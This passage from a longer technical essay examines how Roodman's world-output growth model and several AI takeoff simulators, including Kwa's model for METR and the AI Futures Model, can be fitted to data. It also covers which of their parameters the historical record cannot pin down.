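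These parameters come from the full record, so they already reflect the industrial revolution. In a stricter test, Roodman refitted the model to the data before each date and simulated forward. Actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of the simulations based on data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the earlier surprises. The four values since 1990 all fall at low percentiles. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, and that the model is too rigid to produce such a break.

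### Growth since 2019

The record ends in 2019, just before the pandemic. According to the International Monetary Fund, whose growth rates Roodman used for his most recent years, world output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, rose by more than 6 percent in 2021, and then grew by between 3 and 4 percent a year up to 2025. Output therefore grew by roughly 19 percent in six years, or 2.9 percent a year. For an economy the size of 2019's, the equation gives a growth rate of 7.1 percent a year. Its median forecast for 2025 output is about $113 trillion in the dollars of the series, while the actual figure is about $88 trillion.

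This miss is smaller than it looks by the model's standards, because about one simulated path in six would have ended even lower. The paths spread this widely because the shocks are large. At the output of 2019, σ · Y^(B/2) is 0.10, so the equation allows growth to vary by 10 percentage points from one year to the next. Real world growth has stayed between about −3 and +7 percent every year since 1950. With shocks this large, a decade of slow growth does not clearly contradict the model, and the long run of low results since 1990 is better evidence against it than any single forecast.

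Restarting the model from 2025 output with the same parameters moves the median explosion date from 2047 to about 2050. That date depends mostly on a growth rate of 7 percent, which the world has not reached. With actual growth of about 3 percent and the same B, the explosion is about 60 years away, because the wait without noise is 1/(Bg), where g is the growth rate.

### One law or several eras

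Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of the paper, raised two objections to this line of work in 2020. He argued that the ancient data are too speculative to show growth rising in proportion to the size of the economy, and that a few separate eras, each with its own growth rate, explain the evidence at least as well as one accelerating law.

Roodman's own series gives both objections some support. The next table shows average growth before the modern period.

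| Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| 4000–1000 BCE | 0.07% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 CE | 0.17% |

Output was more than five times as large in 1000 CE as in 1000 BCE, yet it grew more slowly in the thousand years before 1000 CE than in the three thousand years before 1000 BCE. These four numbers could be a noisy acceleration, or they could be a farming era with fairly constant growth of 0.08 percent a year, as Hanson's doubling time of 860 years implies, followed by something new. A 75 percent error in population at the year 1 could reverse the order of the second and third rows.

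Estimates for still earlier times are more uncertain. For the hundreds of thousands of years before farming, Hanson replaced Deevey's population figures with newer ones. Roodman went back to Deevey's figures after finding what looked like a tenfold arithmetic error in one of the newer sources.

To the first objection, Roodman can reply that large errors in the ancient figures moved B only between 0.49 and 0.62 in his checks. But those checks keep the industrial revolution in the record, and a jump from 0.1 percent growth to 3 percent gives a positive B whatever happened before it. The estimate would be much more convincing if data from before 1700 produced it on their own. When Roodman fitted the model to early data alone, the search often failed to find an answer, and it became stable only when the data extended to around 1500.

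He answers the second by appealing to simplicity. One equation with four parameters roughly reproduces twelve thousand years of world output, and declaring a new era whenever it fails adds assumptions that may be unnecessary. He adds that Hanson's eras arrive faster and faster, so a long enough series would also end in a singularity.

This second point is fair, but the two views still lead to different forecasts for the coming decades. Growth should already be speeding up if a single law holds, whereas with separate eras it can stay near 3 percent for a long time and then jump. The record contains too few jumps to predict when the next would come. If the era did change, a model without eras would produce the pattern seen here, with a run of high percentiles in the nineteenth century and low ones since 1990. The residuals therefore suggest that Garfinkel's reading describes the last two centuries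 better, but the earlier data are too poor to choose between the two views.

### Population, ideas and the model with several factors

Tom Davidson, then Roodman's colleague, made a more specific objection in 2021. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. The demographic transition, the shift to small families as countries grow richer, broke this loop. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved. On this account, extrapolating the long record is a mistake unless something replaces population growth as a source of new ideas. Davidson thinks AI could, because a richer economy can build more machines that do research.

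Roodman accepts the slowdown, and in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* he says nobody can tell whether it is permanent or a pause of a century or so. He also regards AI as the most plausible route to a new acceleration. He and Davidson therefore disagree less about the future than about what B = 0.55 is evidence for. If Davidson is right, the estimate reflects an economy in which higher output led to a larger population, and it is weak evidence of how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

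Research on innovation suggests a lower figure. Under some assumptions, chiefly constant returns to inputs other than technology, Roodman converts B into φ, which measures how the level of technology affects the return on investing in more of it:

φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

A B of 0.55 gives φ = 0.2, so past discoveries make new ones slightly easier. But his adaptation of a study of US research since 1930 by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gives φ = −3, meaning that ideas have become much harder to find. With that φ, the formula gives B = 0.15. Growth would still accelerate, but starting from 3 percent a year, the explosion would be more than two centuries away.

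A single variable cannot represent the demographic transition, because GWP has no separate place in it for people. Roodman's paper also contains a model with four factors, namely technology, capital, population and human capital (skills and education). Output is

Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3

and each factor receives part of it:

change in factor i = s_i · A^(φ_i) · Y + δ_i · (factor i)

A negative φ for population makes families smaller as technology improves. Roodman set the coefficients by judgment, from other studies and rough shares of world spending, and did not fit them to the historical record. In one simulation, technology, capital and human capital start at 0.03117, and the economy stagnates for many centuries before exploding around 1800. If they start at 0.03107, the economy never takes off. When he added natural resources that economic activity depletes, the explosion turned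 into a collapse.

These equations have no general solution even without shocks, and Roodman left adding shocks for later. With shocks, there would be no formula like Feller's for the likelihood of the GWP series, so an analyst could use simulation-based inference instead. The simulator is fast enough to run hundreds of thousands of times for ABC or NPE, with the population and GWP series as data.

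She would be estimating sixteen coefficients, four starting values and the size of the shocks from a few dozen dates, about half of them before 1500. Many combinations of values would fit. For example, a weak response of births to technology with strong returns to research could produce much the same past as a strong response with weak returns, but a very different forecast for the next century. To tell them apart, she would need data on the separate links, such as how births respond to income and how discoveries respond to research spending.

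## What AI growth simulators contain and what data exist to fit them

In Roodman's four-factor model, technology improves as total output grows. AI growth simulators model the parts of that link separately. Research effort improves AI, and better AI then does some of the research.

### Four simulators

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, which AI takes over as effective compute rises. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the best AI model, multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Davidson based the effective compute needed for full automation on comparisons with the human brain, and he had to forecast how much less would be enough for 20 percent automation. His settings put human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and newer figures for both move the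 date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

GATE, which the research institute Epoch AI published in 2025, sets its compute requirement in the same way but also models the whole economy. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output is invested in more computing power. With its median settings, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034.

The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, has 33 parameters and was built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In its first stage, AI takes over all coding at the leading company. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments well. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. The group says that only some parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. To make a forecast, the program draws parameters from the forecasters' distributions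 and runs the model forward with each draw, which in Bayesian terms is forecasting from the prior.

### Kwa's eight parameters

Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that model too complex and wrote a smaller one in about 15 hours. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* gives its two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v · [ln(C·S) − ln E]))

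| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| S | software efficiency (S′ is its rate of change) | growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| L | human research labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | computing power | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| f | share of research tasks that AI can do | 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026 |
| α, ζ | returns to labour and to computing power | sum 0.8 to 1, with α making up 12 to 35% of it |
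| β | how quickly further software gains get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
| v | how quickly automation follows effective compute | 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 |
| E | effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | follows from f in January 2026 |

People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. At f = 0.5, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at f = 0.9, ten times as much. The second equation is an S-shaped curve. Raising f from 50 to 73 percent requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v), which is between 4.5 and 67.

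The model is a relative of the running growth simulator. The second equation implies that 1/(1 − f) equals 1 + (C·S/E)^v. Once AI does most of the tasks, the growth rate of software for fixed L and C is therefore proportional to

S^(αv − β)

so αv − β plays the part of B. Over the ranges in the table it lies between about −0.98 and −0.07 and is never positive. Software progress cannot explode by feeding on itself in this model, whatever data an analyst fits it to. Kwa made this choice on purpose, to be conservative. Growing staff and computing power still carry the median run to 99 percent automation in 2032.

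He drew the parameters from triangular distributions, which peak at one value and fall in straight lines to zero at both ends. He describes the ranges as basically educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around.

### How new evidence changes the forecasts

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts roughly every quarter. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* added three newly tested AI models to the data on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. Daniel Kokotajlo then cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks full coding automation requires, measured at 80 percent success rather than 50, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date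 for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Opus 4.6 raised the latest data point, helped to shorten the doubling time and lowered the requirement. A likelihood would count it once, but nothing in this procedure prevents double counting.

In August the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate when coding will be fully automated. One uses company revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus 1 would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to rise from 1 to 19, which puts full automation in spring 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting value. Starting from the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's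 staff reported would move it to autumn 2027, while starting from Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, which comes from an experiment by METR, would move it to spring 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence, although the same people guessed the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while guessing, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output when he set his uplift values. Each forecaster then chose weights for the three methods and adjusted the combined result by judgment. In an earlier exchange, one of the AI Futures Project forecasters gave "vibes" as the biggest remaining reason the two men's forecasts differ.

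The group also compares events with *AI 2027* and summarises the result as a single pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put it at 65 percent of the scenario's speed and later at about 75 percent. This amounts to fitting one parameter, which works only if everything is late by the same proportion. But by November, the group's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was five months ahead of the scenario.

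### The observable record

| Series | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | more than 600 AI models since 2012 | partly inferred |
| Research staff | internal company records | mostly private |
| Algorithmic efficiency | no direct measurement | depends on the measure of capability |
| Task time horizon | since 2019, one value per tested AI model | very imprecise for the best models |
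| Revenue | several years, at irregular dates | also depends on prices and demand |
| Speed-up of researchers | a few surveys and experiments | self-reports and selection |

Epoch AI maintains the main database of training compute. According to *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, a preprint on Research Square, Epoch uses company disclosures where it can and otherwise estimates compute from hardware, training time, or the AI model's size and performance. An analyst who uses these estimates to measure how performance depends on compute partly recovers Epoch's own assumptions.

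Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute better methods need to reach the same capability, so estimates of it vary with the measure of capability. Kwa lists algorithmic efficiency as one of the two main uncertainties. The input series in the AI Futures Model are also rough, and by August nobody had updated them since December.

Time horizons are the most useful public series. The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled about every 4.7 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, and every 3 months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. This apparent acceleration is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because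 the test contains few tasks that long. Even if the GPT-5 figure were exact, that interval would allow a doubling time from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 of anywhere from 1.3 to 7.3 months.

Revenue is Todd's favourite measure in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* because it is harder to manipulate. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. A company's revenue rises with capability, but also with the share of computing power it devotes to customers and the margin it charges.

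How much AI speeds up researchers matters most for these simulators, but it has the weakest data. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that these answers are too high. Experiments avoid self-reports, but METR (2026) explained in February that many developers now refuse to take part because they would have to do some of the tasks without AI. The people who benefit most from AI drop out, which biases the measured speed-up downwards.

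### What 2026 adds

Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026 but judged this infeasible, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. Data from those years can show how fast compute and capability grew, but they provide almost no evidence of how strongly automation feeds back into progress.

METR published the first substantial measurement of that effect in November 2026, based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Scores on a capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including AI models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current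 acceleration.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). This estimate allows a rough forward test of Kwa's model, which he published in February. In his equations, AI multiplies the pace of research by (1/(1 − f))^α. With every parameter at the middle of its range, f rises from 0.375 in January to about 0.56 in November, and the speed-up is only 1.2. A draw reaches 1.7 only if f, v and α are all near the favourable ends of their ranges.

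The model may be too cautious, or the estimate of 1.7 may be too high, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would account for a speed-up of 1.24. Tadepalli also cites a survey in which OpenAI's median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the newest AI. He calculates that this means researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, whereas Anthropic's informal staff polls reached 12. The survey compared the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

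*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI released on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. This success rate can't be used as f, because f is a share of all research tasks and researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose that tasks of this length fill 10 hours of a 40-hour week and that a researcher delegates half of them. A success rate of 46 percent then saves her 2.3 hours, or 6 percent of the week, not counting the time she spends checking the agents' work. Her output per hour of her own work rises by a factor of 1.06, while f = 0.46 would imply 1.85. The true share could be well above 6 percent, because agents also do shorter and longer tasks, but it can't be calculated from this success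 rate alone.

The change in the success rate looks more useful than its level. If the success rate followed the same S-shaped curve as f, and effective compute grew 13-fold a year as Kwa assumes, the rise from 23 to 46 percent in seven months would give 1/v = 1.4, slightly faster than the fastest value he allows. This estimate holds only if staff delegated the same mix of tasks in both months. As agents improve, people tend to give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

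### Attempts at a fit

Few published studies have tried to fit AI growth models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well they predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. The method is sound, but the curves do not model the research process, so they cannot show whether the acceleration came from a feedback loop or a one-time improvement in training.

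Lifland and colleagues came closest to fitting a full simulator. They drew parameters from their existing distributions, ran the AI Futures Model, and kept the runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. This is rejection ABC with one summary statistic. In the runs they kept, the median date for an AI that surpasses the best human researchers is February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast became slower.

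Before METR's study, even the group's most aggressive distribution gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more. The retained runs therefore come from the tail of a prior that the forecasters set by judgment, and the forecasters had little reason to think carefully about the shape of that tail. A surprise this large can also mean that the simulator is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors but reached no firm conclusion.

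The posterior also depends on the width of the filter. To simplify, suppose that the speed-up is either 1.2, with prior probability 96 percent, or 1.7, with 4 percent. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If we treat that range as a 90 percent interval, the standard deviation is 0.25 in logarithms. An estimate of 1.7 is then only 2.6 times as likely if the true speed-up is 1.7 as if it is 1.2, so the posterior probability of 1.7 is 10 percent. With half the measurement error, it would be about two-thirds, and with a narrow filter, 100 percent. The group also had other evidence, including simple extrapolations that pointed to 2027 or 2028, but its forecast relied on the METR study more than on any other source.

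*Automation Thresholds* is the one attempt that uses simulated moments. It estimates four parameters of a growth model: the efficiency of AI research, the amount of AI capital at which that efficiency peaks, and the rates at which this capital forms and wears out. Most of its targets are forecasts, inferences or normalisations rather than observations. The date at which the economy crosses the threshold, 45 to 47 years from now, comes from "projection models", and long-run productivity growth comes from expert forecasts. AI's share of research effort, 41 percent, is inferred. Two further targets are normalisations, which leaves four moments for four parameters. The preprint reports an excellent fit, but this does not test the model because there are as many parameters as moments.

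Other parts of the preprint are inconsistent. The calibrated model starts with productivity growth of 4.6 percent a year in 2024–2025, but the same appendix gives a model value of 1.0 percent for 2024 in its check against history. The effect of the compute parameter on growth after 80 years is +0.81 in a footnote and +0.03 in a table. The text also describes Claude 3.5 Opus and Gemini Ultra 1.5 as frontier systems, although neither was ever released. The standard errors come from adding an assumed 10 percent noise to the targets, so they reflect that assumption. The preprint shows one way to set up simulated moments for such a model, but its estimates are not usable.

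### Whether these models need likelihood-free methods

Once the parameters are drawn, Kwa's model contains no randomness. Its equations give one path for S and f, and a computer can solve them very quickly. An analyst who wants a likelihood only has to describe the measurement errors. If z_i is an observation, h_i(θ) the model's value for it and τ_i the standard deviation of the error in logarithms, then, up to a constant,

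log-likelihood = −½ Σ [(ln z_i − ln h_i(θ)) / τ_i]²

The AI Futures Project's filter gives two speed-ups, 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, and this example uses τ = 0.25 for both. Values in the middle of Kwa's ranges predict 1.13 and 1.19, with a log-likelihood of −1.05. The most favourable values of f, v and α predict 1.43 and 1.78 if software keeps improving fivefold a year, with a log-likelihood of −0.26. The likelihood is therefore only 2.2 times as high under the second setting. At a millisecond per run, MCMC could evaluate 100,000 settings in under two minutes, without a tolerance or a neural network. The same approach would work for the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model, though with so few observations most of their posteriors would resemble their priors. GATE takes more computation because it has to solve for investment, so an emulator might help.

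Choosing τ is the hard part. Errors in the two speed-ups are probably correlated, since both depend on similar judgments about how much of the acceleration AI caused. Treating the errors as independent would overstate the evidence.

Three additions would make the likelihood harder to compute. The first is shocks inside the dynamics. A breakthrough such as reasoning models raises S suddenly, and the gain carries into all later research, so it cannot be modeled as measurement error. Such shocks make S a hidden quantity, but Kwa's model has no others, so the grid method from the two-parameter growth simulator would still work.

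Models of competition between companies are more difficult to fit. Each company has its own software, staff and computing power, and each learns from the others' products. With five companies and three hidden quantities each, a grid would be far too large. ABC or NPE would be the natural choice, as for other agent-based models, unless the public data were frequent and informative enough for a particle filter.

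Selective reporting may matter most in practice. Companies decide what to publish, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, a safeguard that companies' own statements lack. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up of its research below a factor of 2, while the private version said a higher factor was plausible.

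Selective publication can badly distort a fit. Suppose the true speed-up is 1.2, estimates have a standard error of 0.25 on the log scale, and companies publish only estimates above 1.5. About one estimate in five would be published, and those would average 1.7. An analyst who knew this rule could divide each estimate's density by the probability of publication and keep an ordinary likelihood. But real publication decisions depend on rivals, investors and security concerns, and nobody can write down their probability. The analyst could instead add a rough publication rule to the simulator and use ABC or NPE to compare simulated published figures with the real ones. The rule would then need its own parameters and a prior.

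## Which parameters of AI growth simulators the record cannot separate

Some parameters of these simulators would remain undetermined even with complete and honest figures from every company. Research staff, computing power and software efficiency have all grown fast and fairly steadily at the same time, so one has rarely changed without the others.

### Researchers or computing power

In Kwa's model for METR, software efficiency S grows at the rate

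S′/S = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

with L for human labour, C for computing power and f for the automated share of tasks. Before 2025 f hardly changed. If software also grew at a steady rate, the right-hand side stayed constant. The growing inputs then just made up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements:

β · g_S = α · g_L + ζ · g_C

Each g is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. Kwa has labour doubling each year (g_L = 0.69), computing power growing 2.6-fold (g_C = 0.96) and software efficiency growing fivefold (g_S = 1.61). One equation cannot determine three unknowns, and both settings below satisfy it.

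| Setting | α | ζ | β | α/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-heavy | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Labour-heavy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.98 |

With suitable units for L and C, the two settings produce identical software histories, so no fitting method could choose between them.

They differ once AI does the research. Suppose that AI replaces every researcher and the stock of chips stays fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour is proportional to S and

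S′/S ∝ S^(α − β)

Progress driven by AI labour alone therefore accelerates only if α/β is above 1. If software is still improving fivefold a year at the handover, its efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 1/((α − β) · g_S), or 1.6 years, under the labour-heavy setting. Under the compute-heavy setting, progress slows, and software becomes only about five times as efficient over the same period.

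The labour-heavy setting can meet even the stricter condition in Kwa's own model, αv > β. At the fast end of his range for v, αv is 0.53 and β is 0.40.

Kwa's prior rules this out. It puts labour's share of the combined returns, α/(α + ζ), between 0.12 and 0.35. The compute-heavy setting lies at the lower edge of that range, while the labour-heavy setting has a share of 0.89. Among settings that fit steady growth, α/β exceeds 1 only when the share is above 0.51. After a fit to steady growth, Kwa's prior gives acceleration by AI labour alone zero probability, whereas a uniform prior on the share from 0 to 1 gives it 49 percent.

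The same record of steady growth does narrow the range for β, from 0.3–1 to 0.43–0.57, when combined with Kwa's ranges for the other two parameters. That would help his forecast, because β and the speed of automation affect his forecast date for 99 percent automation the most. Labour's share hardly affects it, since both inputs grow quickly in his model. The ambiguity matters much more for forecasting what happens when the supply of researchers and chips stops growing.

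Spending data offer one way to set labour's share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a laboratory minimises the cost of a given amount of research, each input's share of spending equals its share of the returns. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With a share of one third, α/β is 0.62, and software progress would not accelerate on its own. But a laboratory can only guess how much an extra chip or researcher would contribute, so its spending reflects those guesses.

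### What long research records reveal

Economists have the same difficulty with much longer series. They commonly assume that technology A grows at the rate

A′/A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

where I is research effort, θ a constant and λ plays the part of α. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show that if A and I both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio λ/β, which equals the growth of A divided by the growth of I. For the US economy from 1948 to 2014, using data that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compiled, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, so the ratio is about 0.27.

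To estimate λ and β separately, an analyst needs the two series to vary somewhat independently, but in these data their correlation is 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation ρ multiplies the effective sample size by 1 − ρ², which reduces 67 yearly observations to about 3. When Erdil and colleagues fitted a random version of the law, they estimated β at 5.4 (standard error 2.5) and λ at 1.3 (standard error 0.8). They could not reject λ = 0, which would mean that research effort has no effect on productivity.

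Forecasters therefore have to assume a value for one of the two parameters. Bloom and colleagues assumed λ = 1 and obtained a β of 3.1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which gives almost the same ratio of β to λ. For steady growth, the choice between these pairs makes almost no difference. But if AI suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, growth would at first rise tenfold under the first pair and 5.6-fold under the second.

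For AI research itself, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Their central values for λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields, which would mean acceleration after full automation, but two of the three 90 percent intervals include values below 1. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. An analyst who credits researchers with gains that came from more chips will overestimate the ratio. With Kwa's growth rates, if the compute-heavy setting is true, an analyst who leaves out computing power gets g_S/g_L = 2.3 instead of 0.21.

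Software efficiency is also poorly measured. Most estimates use training efficiency, the reduction in the compute needed to train a model of given ability. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on inference efficiency, the reduction in the compute needed to use the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also distinguishes two effects of better technology, which lets each chip supply more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Kwa's S drives both effects, and one efficiency series is not enough to estimate the size of each.

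Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing between labour and computing power by combining them into one measure of effort. They assume that effort and software efficiency both grow threefold a year, which gives a return to research of 1. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires

(return to research) × (effect of capability on effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI. A one-point rise in the index has recently raised research productivity by roughly 9 percent, and a one-unit rise in the logarithm of efficiency adds about 6.5 points. With a return to research of 1, the product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.59, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although they think the 9 percent figure is rising. Their paper also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all parts of the training process are included. Using that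 estimate and changing nothing else raises the return to research to 2.1 and the product to 1.2.

### How easily researchers and computing power replace each other

Kwa's equation assumes that doubling research labour always multiplies the pace of research by 2^α, however scarce computing power becomes. A more general equation adds an elasticity of substitution, σ. When the wage rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its computing power per researcher by σ percent. Kwa's equation has σ = 1. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and unlimited labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and research can rise only by a factor of

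(1 / compute's weight)^(σ/(1−σ))

even with infinite labour. With equal weights, that limit is 2 for σ = 0.5. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 for a value equivalent to σ = 0.83.

The choice has less effect on forecasts for the next few years. The AI Futures Model's median setting is equivalent to σ = 0.87. At that setting, with equal weights on labour and computing power, a hundredfold rise in labour relative to computing power would multiply research by 6.8, compared with 10 in an equation like Kwa's.

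In 1978 Diamond, McFadden and Rodríguez proved that market data for a single economy cannot reveal σ without further assumptions. Stewart and Li, in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*, explain the theorem. Even a complete history of output, inputs and prices fits any value of σ, because technology may also have favoured one input over the other. For a laboratory with constant σ,

growth of (C/L) = σ · growth of (wage / price of compute) + (σ − 1) · b

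where b is how much faster technology raises the effectiveness of computing power than that of labour. Suppose that the relative wage rises by 0.4 a year in logarithms and computing power per researcher by 0.6. With σ = 1.5 and b = 0 the equation holds, since 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. It also holds with σ = 0.5 and b = −0.8, since 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. In the second case technology makes researchers more productive, and each of them needs more computing power to keep up. The general level of technology can adjust so that both versions also match output.

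A thousandfold increase in AI labour would distinguish the two cases. With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, it would multiply research by about 170 in the first case and by 2 in the second.

The usual response is to restrict b. If b is the same every year while the relative wage grows at varying rates, the two versions make different predictions. In a year when the relative wage rises by only 0.2, the first predicts a rise of 0.3 in computing power per researcher and the second a rise of 0.5. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, tested such methods on artificial data and found that an analyst can recover both σ and b under some conditions, especially by fitting output and input demand together and measuring every variable relative to a baseline value.

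Stewart and Li then applied a version of this approach to Canadian data from 1961 to 2012. They allowed technological progress to speed up or slow down, and found several peaks in the likelihood but no clear estimate of either quantity. The approach had worked on artificial data only under the assumption about b, which may not hold for the real data.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They defined the compute input either as total research compute or as the number of experiments nearly the size of the largest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. The table gives both estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

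| Data | Raw computing power | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Other compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, so the estimates in the second column amount to zero. The inputs replace each other easily under the first definition and hardly at all under the second. This is an example of the 1978 theorem, because dividing by training compute means that each chip contributes less research as frontier models grow, which is a negative b. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness tests as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 is below 1 and the rest of its column is above 1.

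The conclusion about an intelligence explosion depends on which column's σ is used. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is again that the returns to effort exceed β. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so that discoveries make further discoveries easier. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant human staff, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The second column also has a data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every laboratory and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data cannot show how laboratories trade experiments against staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. Getting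 the ratio wrong would cause no further problem if the true ratio were constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

### The top of the S-curve and the next doubling

Kwa's curve for f approaches 100 percent, while the AI Futures Model uses a ceiling of 105 percent so that AI eventually does all coding. Kwa calls the 105 percent figure somewhat arbitrary. Early data only weakly constrain the ceiling. Suppose f was 5 percent at first and 30 percent after effective compute rose 100-fold. Three curves with different ceilings fit both observations exactly, and each has a slope within Kwa's range.

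| Ceiling | f after a 10-fold rise | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 30% | 55% | 60% |
| 100% | 13% | 30% | 78% | 97% |
| 105% | 13% | 30% | 80% | 100% |

A third observation in the middle would help only if it were accurate to within a percentage point. At Kwa's growth rates, going from the 100-fold column to the last one takes 3.6 years. By then, each remaining human task gets 2.5 times the original labour under the lowest ceiling and 29 times under the middle one, while no human tasks remain under the highest.

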